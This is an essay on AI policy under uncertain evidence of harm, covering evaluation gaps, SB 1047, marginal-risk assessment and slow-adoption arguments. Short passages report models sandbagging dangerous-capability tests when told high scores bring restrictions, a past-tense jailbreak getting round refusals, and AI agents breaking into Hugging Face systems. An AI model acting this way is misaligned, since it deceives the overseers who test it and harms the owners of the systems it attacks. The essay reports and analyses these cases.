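# Fast AI progress, slow evidence of harm: the debate over when to act

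## What counts as evidence of harm, and why it arrives late

The evidence dilemma is the difficulty governments face when AI systems gain abilities faster than anyone can collect evidence of the harm they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses the term for general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park set up the report, which reviews research and makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some 30 countries nominate advisers.

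Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may turn out ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. If AI abilities jump suddenly, it may then be too late to limit the damage. Bengio's example of a jump is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. While the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers cannot be sure that a risk has not already arrived. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps both sides of the dilemma but puts more emphasis on the risks of early action, which may entrench measures that do not work or cause harm itself.

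Authors disagree about what governments should do about this. Some want regulators to wait for documented harm. Others expect slow adoption and social resilience to give governments more time. Some would deal with present harms first, while others would act before there is proof. Some favour laws meant mainly to produce the missing evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence.

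### Four kinds of claim

Arguments about AI harm mix four kinds of claim, and voice cloning offers an example of each. Capability claims describe what a system can do, such as imitate a particular person's voice. Test evidence is what a system does in an evaluation or controlled experiment. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Documented harm is damage that someone has observed and traced to an AI system. For example, company executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used voice clones or deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images). Projected harm is harm that people infer from trends, theory or history but have not yet observed. For instance, some researchers warn that deepfakes may make recordings unreliable as evidence in court.

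None of these claims proves the next. Nobody can calculate the number of fraud victims from the 80% figure, and the known frauds do not show whether courts will stop trusting recordings.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that projections should count as evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they prepared after a request from Governor Gavin Newsom. Medicine can give priority to randomised trials because its science is mature, but the science of evaluating AI is not, so they accept modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) alongside observed harm. But simulations and historical comparisons depend on assumptions that observation can correct only after the harm has begun.

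### How fast capability moves

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated that March. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. It also corrected its method between the two estimates, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%, so the sixteenfold rise is approximate.

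The leading model also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that between February 2024 and June 2026 models stayed at the top of the institute's capability index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, if a team needs a year to choose a model, study it and publish, the lead will have changed about seven times by the time its results appear.

If a study finds that an old model helped fraudsters, newer models can probably help them too, unless their developers have added safeguards. A finding of no effect goes out of date much faster, because the next model may succeed where the old one failed.

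Bengio's own review ran into this problem. His team stopped writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. By October 2025 he had decided that one publication a year was too slow for the field, as he explains in the first of two shorter updates (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

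### From a new ability to accepted evidence

Between a new ability and evidence that most experts accept come release, adoption, misuse or failure, detection, attribution, study and publication.

Outside researchers can gather little evidence about an AI system before its release. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Independent scientists cannot build their own copies to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

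Some harms appear only after AI is widely adopted. By the time of the second edition, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Effects on employment or on how children learn may take years of use to appear. Even then, researchers have trouble telling a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

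A model that can explain a dangerous procedure does no damage until someone with the intent, money and materials acts on the explanation. For the most serious kinds of misuse, such people may be so rare that several years without an incident would be little evidence that the models are safe.

Harm often stays hidden after it occurs. Individuals and institutions hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment, and victims of abuse may fear further harm if they speak. Much of the evidence on fake content therefore comes from incident databases, which collect cases but cannot show how common a harm is. Some misuse leaves no trace with any company. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so attackers can download a model and use it offline.

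Attributing harm to AI may be the hardest step. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a news report on Stanford University's AI100 study of November 2026, cites an FBI estimate that the United States lost almost 21 billion dollars to scams and internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The Stanford panel blames AI for much of the increase, but that is a judgement, while the total comes from crime figures. Bengio and colleagues find the same difficulty with cyberattacks, where a rise in recorded attacks may mean that AI is helping attackers or that defenders have become better at detecting them.

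Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, could replace some of this judgement with measurement. They are expensive, and in some fields the law restricts them. Research on biological weapons can breach national security law or treaties, so researchers often test harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies in this field found little or no effect, but their samples were small and their findings went out of date as models improved. A further trial of AI help for novices in biology, with funding from an industry consortium, had not yet reported results when the second edition went to print.

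Publication can add further delay, and evaluators withhold some results on biological and chemical risks because the details could help an attacker. Evidence about remedies arrives no faster. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November 2025, states that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm (Bengio, 2025). A government that acts early may therefore be guessing about both the harm and whether its remedy will work.

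### The evaluation gap

Developers can test a system before release instead of waiting for evidence of harm, but the results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous the system will be in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap.

A test may measure less than its name suggests. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether a claim matches what the test covered. They apply this check to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. To claim the same for specialised science in general, a developer would need results from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions that are not multiple-choice. The claim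 that the model reasons at graduate level is largely unsupported. Supporting it would require, among other things, a wider range of reasoning tasks, including some outside science, and a comparison with established tests of reasoning.

Models with similar benchmark scores can also behave differently once people use them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way to phrase a request. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when the user put it in the past tense.

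A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. This behavior, called sandbagging, could cause tests to miss a dangerous ability.

Test results can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model may do well on a test of hacking skill because its training data included the answers. Testers may also fail to find everything a model can do. Outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by giving the models better supporting software. A regulator therefore cannot correct for these errors by marking every result down by a fixed amount. The European Union's AI Act already allows benchmark performance to be used as one factor in classifying the risk of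 AI models, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that poor tests could produce a false sense of security about unsafe systems or needless restrictions on safe ones.

### How the evidence on each risk has moved

In January 2025 Bengio described the evidence of harm as well established for scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations. He described it as "gradually emerging" for large effects on the labour market, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Experts interpreted this emerging evidence very differently. Some thought these risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

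A harm counted as "established" if it was known to happen, even if it had not been shown to be common. Privacy violations were on the list of established harms although researchers had found no evidence that they were widespread, and there were no reliable statistics on how often fake content caused harm. Someone who wants proof of scale before regulating could accept that every harm on the list happens and still think the scale of some is unproven.

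| Risk | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Established, without reliable statistics on frequency | Well documented, with prevalence and severity still unclear |
| Unreliability | Established | Many failures less frequent, though errors remain common on complex tasks |
| Hacking | Emerging; state-sponsored groups were exploring AI | Criminal and state-associated groups use AI in operations; effect on the number of attacks unknown |
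| Biological attacks | Emerging; one company raised its own risk rating from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out help to novices; evidence of real-world uplift mixed |
| Large labour effects | Emerging; many economists expected new jobs to offset at least part of the losses | No effect on overall employment; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers |
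| Loss of control | Hypothetical; broad agreement that current systems lacked the ability | Still beyond current systems, though relevant abilities had improved |
| Bias and privacy violations | Established | Outside the narrower scope |

Hacking moved furthest, from early exploration to routine use by real attackers. Bengio and colleagues left out bias and privacy (the last row), along with copyright and environmental damage, because they had narrowed the review to risks at the frontier of AI capability, not because they found that the evidence for those harms had weakened.

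The second edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include a later case that bears on loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio examined the case that September. Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory," according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

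The February and September accounts differ partly because they define loss of control differently. In February, Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's September definition covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack on Hugging Face fits the panel's definition far better, because people did eventually stop it. A reader could therefore accept every fact about the attack and still deny that it was a loss of control under the February definition.

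The later evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae reports an estimate by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. A 2026 study by Anthropic found no extra unemployment in those occupations, but did find slower hiring of young people. In Denmark, there was no effect on earnings or hours. The Stanford and Anthropic findings may be compatible if firms hire fewer beginners, who then take other work or stay in education. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with them, unless the effect differs by country or had not yet reached Denmark.

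## The case for requiring evidence of harm before regulating

Some researchers and politicians conclude from such patchy evidence that governments should hold off on strict AI laws until they know more. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that stricter laws should require stronger evidence of risk, with a high standard for "highly committal policy". The seventeen signatories, all from universities and research institutes, worry that a major law could do more harm than good if legislators do not clearly understand the risk.

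Under this rule, a duty to publish test results needs fairly little evidence, since it costs little and a legislature can repeal it, while a ban on releasing a model needs much more evidence.

Someone can want evidence of harm before regulation and still believe that advanced AI may turn out to be very dangerous. The argument is that legislators who have never seen a harm have to guess how it would come about, which systems would cause it and what would stop it. If they guess wrong, companies pay for precautions that protect nobody and the public feels safer than it is. The law may also be hard to repeal, because firms that have paid to comply have a reason to keep it as a barrier to new competitors.

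### What SB 1047 would have required

American politicians argued over this in 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which the blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* summarises as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

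California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to write and publish a safety protocol, including tests for critical harm and conditions for a full shutdown, and to make senior staff responsible for it, as the law blog Inside Global Tech explains. Developers would also have had to assess each model before release. Under the California Legislature's text, the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's Attorney General read the full protocol. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

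People disagreed about how strict SB 1047 was. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum", since developers would need no licence and no agency's permission to train a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered the bill's duties "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. Opponents pointed to developers' liability for what others did with their models. So people who agreed that stricter laws need stronger evidence could still disagree about how much evidence SB 1047 needed.

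### The objections to the bill

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that AI safety science was in its infancy and objected that the bill relied on guidance that did not yet exist. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks, when discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already hurting people. A week later she and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill, and Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists them among the critics who urged him to veto it.

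State legislators then amended the bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They supported its whistleblower protections and public reporting duties, which restrict developers much less. They also wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed for chemical and biological attacks, which would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

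Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the bill would strengthen the largest companies. Its supporters often answered that only a few major firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo worried that those few could gain influence over their regulator. The law could also hurt small companies that it did not cover. Many build products on models that larger companies release openly, and a company liable for what strangers do with its model may stop releasing it. Lofgren cited Meta, which had withheld some models from Europe because of the rules there.

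The Assembly committee rejected one version of this fear. The shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's own control, so nobody could switch off a copy that a start-up had downloaded. Liability might still discourage companies from releasing models in the first place. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* (Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado, 2026) argues that legal uncertainty alone already discourages open releases and favours established companies. Apart from cases like Meta's, though, the entrenchment of large firms under SB 1047 was itself a projected harm.

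Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose what to regulate. It selected models by cost and computing power, but he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, or more so, while the public felt falsely secure. He also objected that large models would face strict rules even when they did simple jobs. He wanted the law to consider how people use a system, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of the bill's opponents, contains a similar complaint, that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

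Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in American and European rules. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 would have stayed in place until the legislature passed another law. Supporters cited this to reassure small firms, but it meant a guess from 2024 could remain in law long after the technology had changed.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science", including analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous month, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure.

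### Two versions of the demand for evidence

Fortune (2024) reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047. His firm invests in AI companies and has money at stake in how governments regulate them. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. AI systems already fall under laws and policies that governments have developed for computers over decades. He accepts that a new technology sometimes needs new policy, as the internet did when computer worms appeared.

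Casado supports his case with two false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, but much more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security threats. People also feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of it. These cases show that widespread fears can be wrong and that laws based on these two would have been wasted, but they are weaker evidence about later, far more capable models.

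Casado also defines marginal risk more narrowly than most researchers do. He means "a new class of risk" that requires a basic change in policy, while Bommasani and colleagues mean any additional risk compared with existing technology. If AI made an old kind of fraud ten times as common, Bommasani and colleagues would call that a large marginal risk, but under Casado's definition there might be none, because the fraud is not new.

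They also disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Casado would rely on existing law. Bommasani and colleagues want transparency requirements for advanced models, perhaps a public registry, and an early-warning system based on laboratory tests and real-world monitoring. They also want experts to agree in advance on a blueprint for responding to possible developments, such as a new model capability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of high evidentiary standards, quotes both articles as examples of the same demand, although only Casado would leave the law unchanged.

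By July 2025 all seventeen signatories had changed their emphasis. In a follow-up article with three new co-authors, they dropped the call for a high evidentiary standard and warned that appeals to evidence had sometimes served to justify inaction, as when tobacco companies played up inconclusive studies. They told policymakers not to remain idle and asked them to require more disclosure from major AI companies and to protect outside researchers from legal action. They still recommended focusing on marginal risk, but left the blueprint, their main proposal in 2024, for future work.

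### How to assess marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing how much misuse open-weight models add to what would happen with closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper applies the method to software that automatically finds security flaws in other software, and to intimate deepfakes, which are sexual images altered to show a real person without consent.

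| Step | Automated search for security flaws | Intimate deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Assess the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
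| 3. Assess existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for people who report flaws; defenders can run the same tools | Platforms can remove known images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open-weight model | Non-experts can make images of a specific person; several incidents had caused clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Difficult, since the models run on a phone; action against specially adapted models and distribution can help |
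| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them; better models do not greatly favour attackers | People will keep misusing models that are already public |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The second step rules out many alarming claims. An open-weight model that gives someone biological information already on Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. But open-weight models can still add a high marginal risk to an old crime. People had made fake sexual images with Photoshop for years before open-weight models made the work much easier and let users produce images of a chosen person.

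Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that these studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that they were wrong. Lofgren cited their paper in her letter to Wiener for the claim that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The paper supports the claim that evidence was lacking, but it does not show that the risk was low, because there was too little research to settle the question for most kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues add that their method cannot weigh a model's risks against its benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

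Their finding on intimate deepfakes has held up. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes the harm as well documented. Legislators also responded to it; according to Newsom, the California legislature sent him bills in 2024 on current risks that included deepfakes. The demand for evidence did not prevent regulation here, but many people had become victims by the time there was enough evidence.

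The result for security flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly favour attackers. Two years later, that assumption looked much less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Major companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, according to Lawfare. In June the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. On *Cyber resilience in an AI world*, a podcast from Casado's own firm, a16z, guest Anne Neuberger said the threat landscape has "fundamentally changed", though she added that defence may improve as well.

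Mythos was not open-weight, so these events do not refute a finding about open-weight models in 2024, but they show how soon such a finding can go out of date. They are also relevant to Newsom's objection to size limits, because both models came from leading developers of the kind SB 1047 targeted.

### Small increases that add up

If regulators compare each new model only with the previous one, they can miss a large rise in risk. As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of novices can carry out a dangerous procedure with the help of a search engine, that each new model raises this share by 3 percentage points, and that a regulator has decided to act when the marginal risk reaches 5 points. No model would reach that threshold when compared with the previous one, even though the second model would already put the share 6 points above the level with a search engine.

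| Tool | Novices who succeed | Rise over the previous tool | Rise over the search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 5% | | |
| Model 1 | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Model 2 | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Model 3 | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Model 4 | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Model 8 | 29% | 3 points | 24 points |

A regulator that compares each model with the previous one never acts, even though the success rate has risen almost sixfold by the eighth model. If it compares each model with the search engine instead, it acts at the second model. If new models keep taking the lead at the recent rate, eight will arrive in little more than a year.

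Small increases are also harder to detect. By a standard statistical formula, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 14% to 17%, but fewer than 50 in each group for the rise from 5% to 29%. A series of small trials could therefore show "no significant effect" every time while the risk kept growing.

Defenders of the marginal-risk method can reply that it does not require a comparison with the last model. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest internet search engines as a baseline. An early version of SB 1047 contained a marginal-risk test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a model of the size the bill regulated. Developers could not have weakened that test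 by releasing one large model after another, because the comparison was with having no such model at all.

This reply succeeds if regulators keep the baseline fixed. Casado's baseline is "existing computer systems", and by 2026 those include several generations of chatbots. A company deciding whether to release another model can reasonably compare it with the latest ones, because withholding it will prevent little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. But a legislature deciding whether the industry needs new rules should compare today's models with the tools people had before the first of these chatbots.

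### Harms that come suddenly

Evidence about deepfakes accumulated case by case, so legislators could learn from the early ones. They might not get that chance with an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, because the first documented case could be the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. Legislation also takes time to have an effect. Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, its yearly audits would have started fifteen months later. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, nobody could recall the copies, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. For this reason, the newsletter Transformer argues that governments should regulate proactively and prevent companies from releasing systems that could do serious damage.

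Most people who ask for evidence, including Newsom, do not insist on observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues want early warnings to come partly from tests of dangerous capabilities, so that society can prepare before those capabilities cause harm. In their later report for California, they also accept modelling and simulation as evidence. Accepting such evidence answers much of the objection, but it means no longer waiting for harm. The dispute is then over how far test results can justify a binding rule. Casado cannot give this reply as easily, because he dismisses the existing discussion of marginal risk as "research questions and hypotheticals".

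The restrictions of June 2026 suggest that governments can sometimes act within weeks. Officials imposed them in response to warnings rather than a catastrophe, and soon lifted them. A temporary restriction commits a government to less than a permanent law does, so it should need less evidence. But a ban on access could work only because Anthropic controlled Mythos. Officials knew about the danger because the company had announced the model and let others examine it.

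Lofgren and Eshoo's controls on physical tools offer some protection against sudden attacks with biological or chemical weapons, but none against an attack that needs only software. Governments can justify these controls by pointing to risks that exist without AI.

Those who want strong evidence can also point out that almost any imagined disaster might come suddenly. Legislators cannot prepare for all of them, so they need some other way to choose. They need some evidence that a danger is plausible and that the proposed rule would reduce it. For a sudden and irreversible harm, it is more reasonable to require this evidence than to require a documented case.

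### The position in late 2026

In October 2026 a Bloomberg editorial, published in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argued for "prudence more than panic". OpenAI had just withheld a new model over safety concerns, and AI agents had been involved in several alarming incidents. The editors attributed those incidents to failures of oversight and engineering that known security practices could reduce. They added that hackers using AI had used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication.

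That last point shows why the definition of marginal risk matters. The hacking cases are reassuring if only new kinds of attack count, as Casado suggests. But if any increase counts, as in Kapoor and colleagues' method, faster and more sophisticated attacks are the evidence a regulator should look for.

The editors still asked Congress for new laws that would require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, clarify liability when models harm third parties, and fund government testing of high-risk models. In 2024 Lofgren had objected to SB 1047's liability rules because the standards they relied on did not exist yet. Casado's firm, a16z, has changed its position less. In January 2026 it still held that existing law should apply to AI, and that any new law should be evidence-based, define the marginal risk and target the harm directly.

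Companies that ask for evidence-based policy do not always supply much evidence themselves. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. University comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. For research articles alone, universities cited about eight times as many as businesses.

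Tran and colleagues conclude that this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic. Their citation counts do not prove a motive. They are a rough measure of how well someone supports an argument, and a company that thinks the evidence of harm is missing may have less to cite. Trade associations, which usually represent the same industries, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the citing to them.

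## The case that AI spreads slowly and society can adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments have more time to respond than the pace of AI research suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies took decades to transform the economy, so institutions had time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor present a similar course for AI as the median outcome but do not give it a probability.

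### Why new methods take decades to change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method, such as large language models, changes little until companies build products with it, people start using those products and organisations rearrange their work around them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes what slows each stage, and Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each.

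| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is expensive |
| Products | An AI code editor | Errors are costly outside the laboratory; much of what organisations know is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn a product's risks |
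| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms have to change, often together |

Games and cars illustrate the gap between methods and products. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving they could add in each round.

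Organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so in testing it partly depended on doctors having spotted the illness.

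Regulation also slows the spread of AI in these areas. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. The forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on regulators continuing to enforce such rules. If a legislature repealed them because AI was spreading slowly, it would remove one cause of the slow spread.

The essay's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by electrifying existing factories, and the large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

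Narayanan and Kapoor draw few economic conclusions from benchmarks because they think the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, while much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing a filing, has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather give professionals an AI product in realistic conditions and measure the difference it makes. Such studies usually find a modest benefit.

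On this account, AI models can improve quickly in tests while causing little visible harm, because few organisations have let them do anything important. In a September 2025 newsletter guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that disappointing new models would not support their view and a breakthrough would not count against it. They expect slow effects even if AI learns to improve itself, since most of the obstacles lie outside the technology.

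If harm is rare because organisations have kept AI away from consequential decisions, we can learn little from its rarity about how safely AI would make them. The thesis that AI spreads slowly is also hard to test soon, because people who expect a transformation in 2035 and people who expect one in 2060 can predict much the same figures for 2026.

### What the adoption figures show

The essay cites figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years, while personal computers reached only 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how much a computer cost and how many hours people spent using it.

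Individuals have since taken up AI in very large numbers, with 700 million weekly users reported in the *International AI Safety Report*, but firms have moved more slowly. About 18% of US firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to Census data discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031, although new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. By contrast, METR's time horizons rose roughly sixteenfold in about a year.

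Large companies are adopting AI faster, but so far their accounts show little benefit. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion, up from 27% a year earlier, were scaling up their use of AI agents. These agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This may be because firms can install a technology long before they learn to profit from it, as happened with electricity. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the agents are not yet very useful.

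None of these figures measures how quickly AI enters consequential work, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor most want to track. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and that employment figures would not show this.

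Slow adoption also does not guarantee that early harm will be small. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), a blog post on the history of car regulation, describes how Britain abolished its speed limits in 1931. In 1934, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely 10% of households owned a car. Britain introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Deaths per kilometre travelled have since fallen by around 99%. Britain adapted, but only after thousands of people had died, most of whom did not own cars.

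### Attackers do not have to wait

Slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from misuse. Attackers need no organisational change, as Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test the system, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, but a fraudster can start using AI without doing any of this.

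Their case against alarm over misuse is separate from their argument about the economy. It depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand an attack and recover from it, which they call resilience. Readers often miss this distinction. As the two point out in their 2025 guide, someone can accept the economic argument and reject the one about safety.

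Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI models to stop much misuse. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender works in marketing or wants to steal passwords. Training a model to refuse such requests may put off casual criminals, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences have to be elsewhere, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Against biological attacks, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders and governments to track dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software.

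The alternative is to limit who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and think it would work much worse for AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. If a country relied mainly on restricting access, a single leaked model or a cheaper way to train one could undo its protection.

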